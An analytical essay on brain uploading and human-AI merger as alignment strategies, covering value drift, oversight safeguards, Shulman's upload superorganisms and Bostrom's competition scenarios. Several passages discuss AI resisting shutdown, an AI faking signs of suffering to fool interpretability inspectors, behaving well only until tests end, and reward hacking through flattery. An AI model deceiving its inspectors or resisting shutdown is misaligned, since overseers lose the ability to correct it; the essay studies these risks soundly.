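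An upload could also become more intelligent through evolutionary search, which requires no understanding of the brain. Engineers would make many copies with small random changes, test them, keep the most capable, and repeat. They could select for high test scores, but not easily for unchanged values. A mutation that made a copy indifferent to other people might even raise its score, because the copy would spend more time working. Most random changes would do harm, so the process would create large numbers of psychologically damaged copies. An upload willing to do this to copies of itself might already lack some of the compassion that made it seem safe. Competition between copies could also change which values are common, even if nobody bred the copies on purpose.

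Evolutionary search might still succeed if the uploads became intelligent enough to work out how to improve themselves without further drift before their values had changed much. Longer rounds would help by giving each generation more time to study how to do this. Engineers could also stop after a modest gain in intelligence and ask the uploads to work on AI alignment. Either plan could fail if anyone else with the technology was less patient. This is a reason to regulate uploading strictly or restrict it to one organisation, but the second option would give that organisation enormous power.

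If something went wrong, the result might be less extreme than with an AI that never had human values. A partly corrupted upload might still care about some of what we value, so the future could fall far short of its potential but still be much better than extinction. But a superintelligence that inherited human cruelty might create a future worse than extinction.

### A thousand years of small edits

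Suppose a project makes a perfect upload of Ana, a kind and sensible doctor. She runs at a thousand times human speed, so she lives 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, and in each subjective year she makes one small edit to her own motivation. She starts by making her memories of patients who died slightly less painful, because they upset her and interrupt her research. Later she edits other feelings that get in the way of her work. Each edit seems reasonable to her, but it also reduces her concern for strangers by 1 per cent.

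After 1,000 edits, that concern has about one 23,000th of its original strength (0.99^1000). If each edit had been equally likely to raise or lower it by 1 per cent, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the concern would typically have ended within about a third above or below where it started. Small edits are therefore most dangerous when something keeps pushing them in the same direction, as Ana's wish to work more efficiently does.

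Whether anyone notices the change in Ana depends on what they compare her with. If psychological tests can detect a change of 5 per cent, comparing her with herself a year earlier will never reveal anything, but comparing her with a saved copy of the original will reveal the change after the sixth edit.

It is harder to say whether the change is bad. Ana would judge herself by her edited values, and might sincerely believe that she had become wiser. Danaher imagines an enhanced person who concludes that it is wrong to bring anyone into existence and that human extinction would be best, and who sees this as a discovery. The saved Ana would probably be horrified, but she would lack a thousand years of thought and experience. A devout European from the year 1026 would be horrified by modern religious freedom, which most Europeans now regard as moral progress. People outside the computer would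 be only a year older and might not be able to follow Ana's arguments, so nobody would have both her knowledge and her original values.

If a person's own values are the standard, it may not make sense to call those values corrupted. But to judge whether they are safe, other people only need to know whether Ana would still let them live, make their own decisions, and stop her if they objected.

Inspectors would have to answer the same questions about an autonomous AI, and could use many of the same methods. They could pause either system, copy it, examine its internal workings, and watch how it behaved in thousands of simulated situations. They could not safely give either one a real opportunity to take over the world, and a highly intelligent mind might recognise a simulation and behave well until it ended. Carlsmith replies, about AI, that we often predict behaviour in situations we haven't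 tested. If you know Bob well, you can be confident, before you ever hand him a knife, that he won't stab you with it. But our confidence in Bob also depends on a lifetime of experience with other people. That experience applies to Ana when she is first uploaded, and much less to an AI.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* takes the opposite view, that an engineered AI would be easier to trust because its makers could trace its values and test it for years. *AGI and Lock-in* also expects that new AI designs could eventually give people more control than uploads would, since designers could make an AI single-minded and its thoughts easy to read. This may be right in the long run, but companies train today's AI systems without fully understanding the motives that result, and *AGI and Lock-in* says that people know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and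 controlling humans.

The original Ana would therefore be easier to judge than a present-day AI, but she might not be after a thousand edits, because human psychology would no longer describe her well. Even a complete record of the edits would not show how they had interacted.

### Slow changes, saved copies and mutual checks

One reply is that others should supervise Ana as she edits herself over a thousand years. She could try each change on a copy first, keep it small and reversible, and wait for others to approve it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests further safeguards for AI systems that would also work for uploads. Before an important decision, an institution could start up a saved copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for its opinion. To reduce the influence of any one briefing, it could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the question.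 For routine work, it could reset the uploads often so that they had little time to change.

Several uploads could also vote. If each of five uploads has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a question because of drift, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But if all five are copies of Ana who have made the same edits, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the majority could still be wrong close to 10 per cent of the time. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends voting as a safeguard only against drift that is effectively random. Uploads of different people, with different histories, would provide a much better check.

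These safeguards take time. If biological reviewers needed a month to study each of Ana's edits, a thousand edits would take 83 years instead of one year. Other uploads could review them faster, but then people would have to trust those uploads. A rival project that skipped the reviews could move far ahead.

Safeguards can also be too strict. If the original Ana could veto everything she disliked, the later Ana could never correct the original's moral mistakes. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution determined to prevent all drift might have to stop philosophical progress. It may be better to let the original veto only catastrophic actions. Someone would still have to decide what counts as catastrophic, which brings back a small part of the problem uploading was supposed to avoid.

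Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if AI systems deserve moral consideration, it would be extremely challenging to keep them aligned without mistreating them. A human upload is an especially clear example. A project trying to keep her aligned would be reading a person's thoughts, waking copies of her to question them, and deleting copies whose edits had gone wrong. The uploaded person might resist these measures even if her values were still good, so resistance alone would not prove that she had become dangerous.

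The safest plan would avoid editing the uploads. A project could upload a hundred carefully chosen researchers and run them together for 20 subjective years. If the copies were accurate, their values might change about as much as other people's do in 20 years. They would do 2,000 researcher-years of work in about a week at a thousand times human speed, or in four years at five times. This is the most convincing version of the enhanced-labour path, but the uploads would be no more intelligent than the original researchers. If alignment requires people more intelligent than anyone now alive, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, someone will have to edit the uploads and risk making their values drift.

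### The standard risk argument for uploads

One premise of the standard risk argument is that an AI could have almost any goal. Uploading weakens this premise because a faithful upload starts with the values of a person others already know. Intelligence still doesn't guarantee good goals, so this advantage lasts only as long as the upload remains similar to that person.

The capability premise still holds, because an edited upload's human origin does not limit how intelligent it can become. The speed premise also holds, since takeoff could be sudden if neuroscience is the last obstacle to uploading.

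The power premise also holds for uploads, and may even be stronger for them, because most people want to stay alive for its own sake and not just as a means to other goals. Carlsmith argues that the usual reasons for seeking power apply about as strongly to human-like motives as to alien ones. People may be fairly nice by default, but they don't readily let others shut them down or rewrite their minds. Hanson thinks that the values of future minds matter less than whether they and we accept the same laws, since strangers with different values can still trade and live in peace. On that view, an upload might only need to obey the law, but it would have to keep doing so after becoming powerful enough to ignore it.

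## Whether merging with AI would solve the alignment problem

An upload starts with a person's values but may lose them as it changes. Merger seems to avoid this by keeping in the system a living person whose values can guide the AI as it becomes more powerful. Whether this would work depends on what the person merges with and which part of the combined system ends up in control.

### Four things called merger

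Sam Altman's essay *The Merge* (2017) uses "merge" loosely enough to cover both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. At least four arrangements are called merging, and they differ in where the goals come from.

The mildest form of merger is to use AI as a tool. A radiologist might ask a program to mark suspicious spots on a scan, then look at them before making a diagnosis. The program may be wrong, but the doctor can ignore or close it. An implant that delivered the same marks straight to the brain would still be a tool.

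A two-way link joins a brain to an AI with its own goals. The AI reads signals from the brain and sends signals back, so each can influence the other. For example, if developers trained a radiologist's AI to get through as many scans as possible, it might learn to make the radiologist feel certain too soon.

An AI module without goals would be more like an extra piece of brain, such as a larger working memory. It would respond when the rest of the brain called on it and start nothing by itself, so all the goals would still come from the person. But it would be difficult to check that a very capable module has no goals.

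In gradual replacement, artificial parts replace the brain's own until none of the original is left. If each part works exactly like the one it replaces, the result is an upload, and the doubts about faithful copying apply to it. If the new parts work better than the old ones, the person also changes.

The philosopher Robert Long distinguishes three ways a brain-computer interface is supposed to help with alignment. Enhancement would make people more intelligent, as in Carlsmith's enhanced-labour path. An alignment aid would give AI developers better data about what people think and value, and would only need to read brain signals, not write them. A merge would join people and AI, and is the only one of the three that is supposed to eliminate the alignment problem.

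Long's division appears in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, who had asked on two forums for a clear account of how merging would make AI safe and received nothing satisfactory. The most thorough case niplav eventually found was a long 2017 article about Neuralink by the blogger Tim Urban, based partly on conversations with Elon Musk.

### The argument of Musk and Altman

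Musk describes the mind as having two layers. The limbic system, a group of structures deep in the brain, is involved in drives such as hunger and fear, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer part, does most deliberate thinking. He hopes AI could become a third layer. In a passage from Urban's article that niplav quotes, Musk says, "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you."

Urban compares the AI layer to the limbic system. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, someone whose AI layer solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves, and disagreeing with the AI would feel like being undecided. At first Urban could only imagine the AI as a voice in his head, but he came to believe that it would be fully him.

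Altman argues that two species will fight if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so everyone should want to be on one team. He expects superhuman AI to arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, and thinks that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario".

The argument for merging starts from the idea that AI is dangerous because it may be a separate agent that is more capable than people and has different goals. Merging would make the person and the AI a single agent, so there would be no separate agent to fear, and any increase in the AI's ability would be an increase in the person's own.

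The argument is weakest where it infers that a mind that feels like one agent has one set of goals. Suppose the AI has a goal that requires more computing power, and its user begins to think he should buy another server. He might ask who would benefit if the suggestion came from an outside voice, but he is less likely to ask if it feels like his own idea. A link that worked as Musk hopes would therefore remove one of the user's defences against an AI with bad goals.

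Merging would not put everyone on one team either. Two merged people who ran competing companies would still compete, and they would be more powerful. People who had not merged might be as far behind them as Altman fears humanity will be behind AI.

### Why a link does not align an AI

In niplav's view, merging with AI wouldn't solve the alignment problem, whether or not the AI is aligned. An aligned AI already pursues what people want, so nobody needs to merge with it to make it safe. If the AI is unaligned, merging gives it access to a human brain without changing its goals.

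Giving an AI direct access to the brain would remove a safeguard. An AI confined to a computer has to persuade people to act for it in the physical world, and people evolved some resistance to persuasion because their ancestors lived among others who tried to manipulate them. Those ancestors never had to resist signals sent directly into their neurons. Engineers could restrict the AI to a few bits and a small region of the brain, but this would make the link less useful, and brain regions are too interconnected for the restriction to be reliable.

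A device that only reads from the brain avoids this danger, although the AI could still use it to learn about human psychology. An AI could also manipulate people without any implant. People who inspect an AI usually rely on software that turns its internal activity into something they can understand. niplav suggests that an AI familiar with this software could alter its own workings so that inspectors saw apparent signs of suffering and felt they should give it more freedom.

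If Omohundro's argument that an AI would resist shutdown is right, an AI would also have a reason to get rid of a human partner who had different goals and could override its decisions.

According to niplav, most proposals for merger amount to faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, examine its network and study its decisions, and a brain-computer interface would only speed this up. If the interface doubled the rate at which a person can check the AI's work, but the amount of work to check doubled every six months, the gain would be gone after six months. A tenfold improvement would last about 20 months.

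In the critique, niplav assumes that AI systems are maximisers (systems that push a single goal as far as they can) because there is no satisfactory mathematical description of the alternatives. Real systems may be partly aligned, doing what people want most of the time and going wrong in some situations. Closer contact could then help, for instance if it let a person follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and stop a bad plan early. But the benefit would come from better supervision, which would not require the person and the AI to become one agent.

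### The cortex and the limbic system

Musk's comparison is encouraging in one respect. The cortex is far better at planning than the limbic system, yet people use much of that ability to get food, safety and company. If a clever part of the mind can serve a simpler part for a lifetime, perhaps an AI could serve a brain.

However, the two parts of the brain work together for reasons that would not apply to an AI. They evolved in one body, and neither can live without the other. Animals whose drives and plans worked against each other left fewer descendants. An AI comes from a company's training run and could keep running on a server after its human partner died.

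niplav calls the comparison leaky, because the limbic system is not a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with goals of its own. In a merger, the AI would eventually be the more intelligent part. It would be in the position of the cortex, and the whole human brain would be in the position of the limbic system.

The cortex does not always serve the brain's older drives faithfully. People use contraception to have sex without having children, which satisfies a drive but defeats the purpose for which it evolved. They also take drugs to suppress their appetite, which weakens the drive itself. These tools are fairly crude. An AI that could write signals into the brain would have much better ones, and might make the person it had merged with feel that they were living a good life when they were not.

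### A simulated merger

Nobody can yet test such a link on people, because implants are too primitive and the experiment would be unethical. At the MIT Media Lab, Constanze Albrecht, Pat Pataranutaporn, Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok and Sheer Karny used a language model in place of the person. Their project, *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, adds a module called an AI-Symbiont, which reads and changes the model's internal activity.

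The method relies on steering, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* explains using character traits. To find the pattern for flattery, for example, researchers record a model's activity when it flatters the user and when it does not, and take the difference. If they add this pattern to the model's activity while it writes, it flatters the user more.

*What If AI Lived Inside Your Mind?* (2026), the published version of the MIT simulation study, uses Meta's LLaMA-3.2 as the simulated human. The module first identifies the kind of task the model is doing, then adds a pattern that either supports the task, which the researchers call augmentation, or opposes it, which they call amputation. If the task is creative writing, for example, strengthening the pattern for factual answers counts as amputation.

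*Deconstruct* (2026), an AI-generated critique of the paper, quotes another example. The simulated human is instructed to be honest about its qualifications and gives a modest explanation. With supporting stimulation, the explanation becomes more careful. With opposing stimulation, the model claims false credentials, oversimplifies and writes as if it were nervous. The researchers take the nervousness as a hint that the model is aware of its deception, but the critique objects that a model trained on human writing would imitate a nervous liar even without such awareness.

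The main result is that opposing stimulation did more harm than supporting stimulation did good. The researchers conclude that the risks of a badly directed neural link may substantially outweigh the benefits of a well-directed one.

Some asymmetry of this kind is unsurprising, because a model that already does a task fairly well has much more room to get worse than to improve. The same is probably true of a healthy brain, so the direction of the result may carry over to people. The size of the asymmetry may not, because a patient might adapt to a device over several months or ask a surgeon to remove it, and a language model of this kind can do neither.

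The simulated module also had no goals of its own, since the researchers decided when it would help or harm. Their experiment supports the part of niplav's critique about access to the brain, but they did not design it to test whether contact with a person could improve an AI's goals.

### When the machine does most of the thinking

Suppose Tomas runs a shipping company and connects his brain to an AI that helps him manage it. He still thinks for eight hours a day, but as the AI does more, its share of their total thinking rises from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

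When the AI does 10 per cent of the combined thinking, it contributes about seven minutes for each hour of Tomas's. It remembers contracts and checks fuel prices. Tomas sets the company's goals, and switching the AI off would only be inconvenient. Competition is no threat to him yet, because the AI could not run a shipping company alone.

Even at this stage, the AI's supplier may have some influence over Tomas. Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs Are Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind* predicts that large companies will rent out wearable AI assistants for a low monthly fee and call them "copilots" or "personal coaches". Such assistants could observe their users closely and talk them into purchases or beliefs that are against their interests. An assistant inside Tomas's head could do the same, and he might not recognise its suggestions as advertising.

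Once the shares are equal, Tomas can't always tell which ideas were his. He still chooses the company's aims, but the AI helps decide which problems he sees. He could switch it off, but he would lose much of what he knows about his business. Rivals that have removed people altogether still make expensive mistakes, so the combination of person and machine may be the strongest competitor in the market.

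When the AI does 90 per cent of the thinking, it does nine hours for every hour Tomas does. If they make ten decisions a day, each gets 48 minutes of his attention and a little over seven hours of the AI's. Tomas wants the company to expand and to treat its crews fairly, but the AI works out what counts as fair. Switching it off would now be like a serious brain injury for him, and the company might not survive.

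By this time the AI may also be better than Tomas at most of the work. niplav expects the AI's weaknesses to limit what the pair can do until that point, and the person to limit it afterwards, partly because it takes time to translate the AI's unfamiliar concepts into terms a human can understand. A rival can save that time by leaving the human out.

When the AI does 99.9 per cent of the thinking, it does almost six weeks of thinking for every hour of Tomas's. If the company now makes 1,000 decisions a day, each gets 29 seconds of his attention and eight hours of the AI's. He can approve or reject a plan but has no time to understand it. The AI can now run the company without him, but he depends on it completely. If it can write to his brain, it could also change what he wants or stop him from objecting.

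Tomas might keep a mechanical switch that the AI cannot reach, but the AI would do 99.9 per cent of the thinking behind any decision to use it.

Someone who does only a small share of the thinking can still be in control. A head of state does very little of a government's work but can still direct it, because officials believe in their duties and courts can punish those who ignore them. An aligned AI might follow Tomas just as reliably, but he would then stay in charge mainly because the AI was aligned, not because it was linked to his brain.

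An AI module without goals would leave Tomas in control for longer. But he would still have to rely on it to fill in whatever his instructions left open, which at 99.9 per cent is almost everything.

A government could try to protect the human share by law, for instance by requiring a licensed person to approve every important decision. Inspectors can easily check whether a person approved a plan, but not whether that person understood it, so Tomas's 29 seconds would probably be enough to comply. Companies in countries without such a law would not need a person's approval at all.

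### What merger could still contribute

Supporters can reply that control may pass to machines gradually even if nobody merges with them. Merged people would at least understand more of what the machines were doing and stay useful for longer.

This argument is good for as long as each side can do things the other can't. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, describes a "symbiotic" division of work in which people and AI have different roles and keep each other in check. It cites studies in which such arrangements do better than full automation or AI help without a clear structure, depending on how well human and machine abilities complement each other in the task. It adds that they work well only if someone designs the coordination. The advantage will shrink as AI becomes able to do the human part of the work, so merger might delay the loss of human influence without preventing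 it.

Another reply is that merger could make AI less of an independent agent. niplav describes a design in which people with brain implants replace the part of an AI system that makes long-term plans, since that part is the most likely to produce dangerous plans. The AI would handle only short-term tasks. A related approach called cyborgism alternates human and AI thinking, with the person directing the work and the AI generating ideas.

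Both approaches aim for the AI module without goals, which is the safest form of merger. But neither clearly needs a brain implant, because a person can steer an AI's writing from a keyboard. They also don't stop other developers from letting a similar AI plan for itself.

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a workshop on brain technology and alignment where 16 researchers and specialists compared six approaches, including brain emulation, cyborgism, and interfaces that extract human knowledge. They generally expected the most beneficial approaches to be the hardest and slowest to develop, but they thought cyborgism would be hard and slow without being especially beneficial.

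The workshop's results are only weak evidence. It lasted two hours, and separate groups ranked the approaches by feasibility, timing and impact. Nobody joined the group on cost, so the organisers did that ranking themselves. Participants also worried that the most useful brain technologies might not be ready until after human-level AI. That concern is more persuasive, and such a delay seems even more likely now than it did in 2023.

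The remaining reply, that interfaces could supply data about human values, belongs to Long's category of alignment aids. When someone rates an AI's answer, the developers usually learn only whether the person liked it. A brain recording might also show that the person found the answer funny, disgusting or slightly worrying, and it might capture reactions they would have trouble putting into words. Developers could train an AI on these signals as well as the rating.

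*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large AI models directly on human brain data. It looks for useful signals at four levels, which it calls perception, valuation, execution and integration. Valuation is the most relevant to alignment. But much of the existing research matches models to activity in the brain's visual, auditory and language regions. Signals from regions involved in social thinking could be added, but the proposal still depends on whether such methods can work at a large scale.

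Recording a reaction is also easier than finding out what someone values. niplav doubts that the brain stores ultimate goals separately from habits and from things wanted only as a means to something else. A smoker's brain may respond strongly to a cigarette on the day she decides to quit. Developers would have to decide whether the craving or the decision was the better guide to her values, and they couldn't determine that from the recording.

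An AI that used brain signals as its reward could also learn to produce those signals without producing what they are meant to indicate. If it gets a reward whenever a person feels satisfied, it may do as well by flattering them as by giving good advice. Chalmers warns of a similar failure, in which an AI fulfils people's values by changing them. A device that only reads from the brain makes this harder, but an AI can still influence people by flattering them through a screen.

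Even so, this is the most promising use of interfaces for alignment. It can begin with devices worn outside the skull, and the volunteers can take them off. They would help train an AI without merging with it.

### Whether the person would survive

Chalmers considers four possible futures for people in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people and superintelligent machines interact little or not at all, which he compares to a society cutting itself off from progress. In inferiority, they share a world, but people matter much less and can't keep up with machines that think enormously faster. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

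He doubts that a biological brain could keep up in the long run, so a merger of the kind Musk describes would be only a stage on the way to gradual replacement. This raises the questions of whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

To answer the first, Chalmers imagines engineers replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes. Their consciousness must either disappear suddenly, fade gradually or remain. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended full consciousness, which is hard to believe. If it faded, the person would at some stage see only in black and white, say, while sincerely describing bright colours. Chalmers concludes that consciousness would most probably remain.

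The second question, whether the person survives, is harder. A perfect duplicate of you would have the same thoughts and memories, but if someone killed you, you would be dead even if the duplicate lived. Having the same organisation is therefore not enough to be the same person. Gradual replacement has the advantage that there is no moment at which one person stops and another starts, and Chalmers is fairly confident that a person would survive it.

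The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that merging would solve the problem. In *Artificial You* (2019), she points out that we don't know whether artificial parts can support consciousness, and that the main theories of personal identity all give reasons to doubt that a person would survive merging. If a person is essentially a living brain, replacing the brain ends the person, and if a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, a radical enhancement may change the pattern so much that someone else is left. People who merged in order to survive might die in the process, and their successors might never realize that this had happened.

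Schneider's worry about enhancement is especially relevant to alignment, because Chalmers's thought experiment uses parts that work exactly like the old ones. If engineers replaced 1 per cent of Tomas's original brain with such parts each month, they would finish in a little over eight years. He would probably still be Tomas, but if the parts also ran at the old speed, he would be no better at supervising his AI. With more powerful parts he might be able to supervise it, but he would no longer think as he did, and the argument that he would survive would no longer apply.

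Whether Tomas survives is also a separate question from whether the merged mind is safe. The merged mind might treat everyone well even though he no longer existed. Or he might survive, fully conscious and sure that he was making the decisions, while the AI's goals determined what the merged mind did.

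## The dangers of copying and speeding up uploaded minds

Merging with an AI changes one person at a time, but an upload is a file, and whoever holds it can run as many copies as their computers can handle. The number of copies alone creates some dangers, even if every copy starts with decent values.

### Copies that die for the group

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that once uploads are easy to copy, those that do best would be groups of related copies who would each accept deletion to further the group's aims. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism, a term biologists use for ant colonies, whose workers die to protect the nest.

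Deletion is useful because people work at their best for only a small part of the day. An employer could save an upload when she is rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If an upload with human habits works eight hours a day at half her best pace, her computer yields the equivalent of four good hours of work a day. Running a fresh copy each hour yields 24 good hours, six times as much, but 24 copies die each day. Members of a superorganism would accept this arrangement, but a copy who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape.

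Shulman expects even larger gains from training. An employer could teach a skill to a million copies in different ways, keep the one that learned it best for the next round, and delete the others. The employer could find out which copies were loyal by staging temptations and inspecting their software. If each copy worked only briefly before deletion, its values would have no time to drift. A group with shared aims could also keep a valuable skill to itself without relying on copyright law, since no member would sell unauthorized copies of her own mind.

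Uploads willing to be copied and deleted may not be hard to find. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives may regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than losing a day's memories. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do. Even a selfish upload has a reason to make unselfish copies. If she is about to split in two and cares equally about both successors, she will want them to care about each other.

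Owners would keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than its computer time cost, so competition would push wages down to the price of computer time. Suppose that price is $1 an hour and an ordinary upload earns just enough to pay it. A superorganism that gets six times as much work from the same hour could offer $2 and still make a large profit, and the ordinary upload could no longer pay for the computer time it needs to run. A country could ban superorganisms, but if upload economies grow as fast as Hanson expects, it would soon be much weaker than a country that allowed them.

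Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of their own population in the retaliation. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost copies after building new computers with the spoils, so the fear of death that deterrence relies on would do little to restrain it.

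Shulman argues that the same coordination could solve problems that ordinary governments have failed to solve. Two countries that distrust each other could send joint teams of inspectors, with copies from both sides, into their most secret laboratories. The inspectors would run inside a sealed program whose code everyone could read. They could send only public messages too short to contain hidden codes, and they would be restored to a saved state after each visit so that they took no secrets home. Such agreements might grow into what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. It could ban weapons of mass destruction and protect a liberal constitution, or impose a permanent tyranny with one police copy for every resident. Shulman concludes that superorganisms make rule by bad values more likely and destructive competition less likely, and that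 people should therefore choose, test and raise the earliest uploads with great care.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that copies of one person would cooperate a little better than strangers, but in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog, he denies that this would produce giant unified groups. Shared values hold small units together far better than large ones. A brain has more consistent goals than a family, and a firm more than a nation. Even if copying makes agreement easier, he thinks it would only make the most efficient group size somewhat larger than it is today.

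Large unified groups also have disadvantages. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to combine what they have learned in one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved version therefore has to rely on a worker who is fairly good at everything, while its rivals employ one copy who has spent ten years on tax law and another who has spent ten years on chip design. If the group lets its members specialise, their values may diverge, and it has to check them constantly. Evolution has already adapted human minds to working in loyal teams, so Hanson suspects that making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

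He thinks property and contracts would achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values. Before an employer makes a copy, the upload can agree that the copy will start with certain funds and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for computer time. Uploads need property law anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying it among copies of the same person would take little extra effort. A commenter on the post adds that sharing a value is not enough, because a million copies of someone who always puts herself first would each put a different copy first.

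Hanson's objection is strong for work that rewards learning, but weaker for work in which an employer wants the same behaviour every time. Guards, censors and soldiers can do much of their job with fixed training, and a ruler may prefer that they learn nothing on duty. No past ruler could reset an army each morning to its state of mind when it swore loyalty, so the history of large organisations is weak evidence about groups whose members can be reset. Superorganisms might therefore make very effective police even if they never dominate the economy.

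### Competition that rewards only work

Even if no group wins, a long contest between uploads could destroy much of what people value. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, notes that people have become richer because output has grown faster than population. Uploads could reverse this in weeks, since a copy is an adult from its first moment. If the economy doubled every four weeks and the number of uploads doubled every week, output per upload would fall to one sixty-fourth in eight weeks. Once income fell to the bare cost of running an upload, any upload that spent time on other activities would fall behind those that only earned money and copied themselves.

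In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the uploads that multiply do nothing but intense, repetitive work. Jokes, friendship and games may have helped our ancestors to reproduce, but they might not help an upload. In the other scenario, uploads begin to rent separate mental modules for arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives. The uploads that hand over the most are the most efficient, until the economy consists of linked modules, none of them conscious, and could have enormous wealth with nobody to enjoy it.

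Some human accomplishments may signal ability, much as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve art and play among uploads. Uploads do not need to attract mates to reproduce, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities with fewer resources. A better reason for hope is that the parts of a human mind may work well only with one another, in which case renting modules would bring little benefit. Bostrom grants this possibility. He argues only that past progress gives no assurance against either scenario, not that either will happen.

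Bostrom argues that uploads who enjoy leisure might not be able to keep living on property they already own, because harder-working rivals might steal it or lobby for laws that take it away. Even if the rivals respected that property, they would claim everything that nobody yet owned, and the leisured uploads' share of the world would keep shrinking. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises a similar worry that uploads might find a way to take the income from investments in upload companies that biological people live on in *The Age of Em*. Retired people today own a great deal that younger workers could use but don't take. However, retired people vote, and many of those workers are their children.

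To protect against ruthless competition, Bostrom proposes taxing the outsourcing of mental abilities and subsidising minds that keep human enjoyments. A country that did this alone would fall behind others, so he concludes that only a singleton, a power with no rival to restrain it, could sustain the policy.

### Minds that join together

Uploads may merge with one another. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and cutting these leaves two separate centres of attention. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, propose the reverse, which is to connect two brains so that their minds grow into one. Merging the minds of living people would probably require millions of implanted connections. With uploads, a programmer could link a neuron in one brain to a neuron in another much as if both were in the same brain, though the two minds would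 still have to learn what each other's signals meant.

An economist joined to a physicist might notice a connection between their subjects that neither knew to ask about. Joined minds could also verify that they shared a goal, and no member would have a reason to leave the work to the others. If joining minds worked well, it would weaken Hanson's objection that specialised copies cannot pool what they have learned.

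Joining minds together would also create new kinds of attack. Sotala and Valpola suggest that an enemy could build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join a rival group. Anyone who joined would expose their own secrets and those that friends and colleagues had confided to them. Two minds that seemed to agree might find after joining that they had meant different things, or might develop wishes that neither had before.

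The main danger is the pressure on people who would rather stay as they are. If one upload is a tenth of a per cent better at contract law than any other and doesn't mind being copied, every employer may choose her. Sotala and Valpola estimate that this difference could give her a reproductive advantage of several millionfold. If willingness to merge with other minds gives a similar advantage, minds that are indifferent to their own identity could soon outnumber the rest, even if nobody is forced to merge. In the extreme case, knowledge would circulate freely, as genes do among bacteria, and only ultimate goals would distinguish one mind from another.

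It is hard to judge whether this would be a loss, because a joined mind might remember being both Albert and Bob and be content. Sebo suggests in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds* that such minds would upset our highly individualistic ideas of what we owe one another. There would also be practical problems. If a joined mind signed a loan contract and then separated, it would be unclear whether Albert, Bob or both had to repay the money.

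### One ruler and a million loyal copies

Uploads could cause disaster even if every copy did exactly what its owner wanted. Suppose a president obtains a million uploads. Copies of himself might each want to be president, so he chooses copies of Marta, a devoted aide.

At the 2026 memo's price per upload, running a million uploads would cost $350 trillion a year, about three times the output of the world economy. If the price fell to $1,000 a year per upload, the total would be $1 billion, which many governments could afford. For another $1 billion a year, a government could run a thousand more copies at a thousand times human speed, if cost rises in proportion to speed.

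Rulers have always depended on other people, who could refuse to help. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused orders to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. If copies of Marta control armed robots and do office work, the president no longer needs soldiers or most officials. An illegal order usually passes through clerks, lawyers and tax inspectors, any of whom might delay it, resign or tell a journalist, whereas the copies would carry it out.

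Workers lose their influence too. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, and a general strike can bring it down. If uploads produce most of the country's income, the president can ignore a strike. He also doesn't need independent experts, because the fast copies can study any subject for him. While his opponents meet for three hours to plan a protest, those copies experience about four months in which to plan the response. He may not even need a successor, since an upload of him would not grow old.

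Elections and courts could continue, but nobody could enforce a result he disliked. Better alignment would strengthen his position, because disloyal copies might otherwise overthrow him.

He would still depend on whoever supplied his electricity, chips and robots, so power-station workers and foreign chip makers could resist him until machines did their jobs. Marta's conscience might also stop him. If one copy refused an order to carry out a massacre, the others would probably refuse too, whereas soldiers in a human army can't be relied on to follow one another in refusing. But he could test the order on her in a simulation first and upload somebody else if she refused.

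*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues that the first person to upload should be selected through a thorough process, and that this upload's most important task should be to work on safeguards for humanity. This is sensible, but whoever owns the project will decide who is uploaded and what the upload works on. A constitution could require the police, the courts and the civil service to use uploads of different people, and forbid any one person to command them all. Shulman's mixed teams of inspectors are a possible model. Such rules would have to be in force before anyone had a million copies, because afterwards there might be nobody able to impose them.

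### Stolen minds

A ruler might also get his copies by stealing them. A stolen upload exposes everything the uploaded person knows, far more than an ordinary file of things she wrote down. She may never find out about the theft, because the original file is still there, and she can't change what the copy remembers the way she could change a stolen password.

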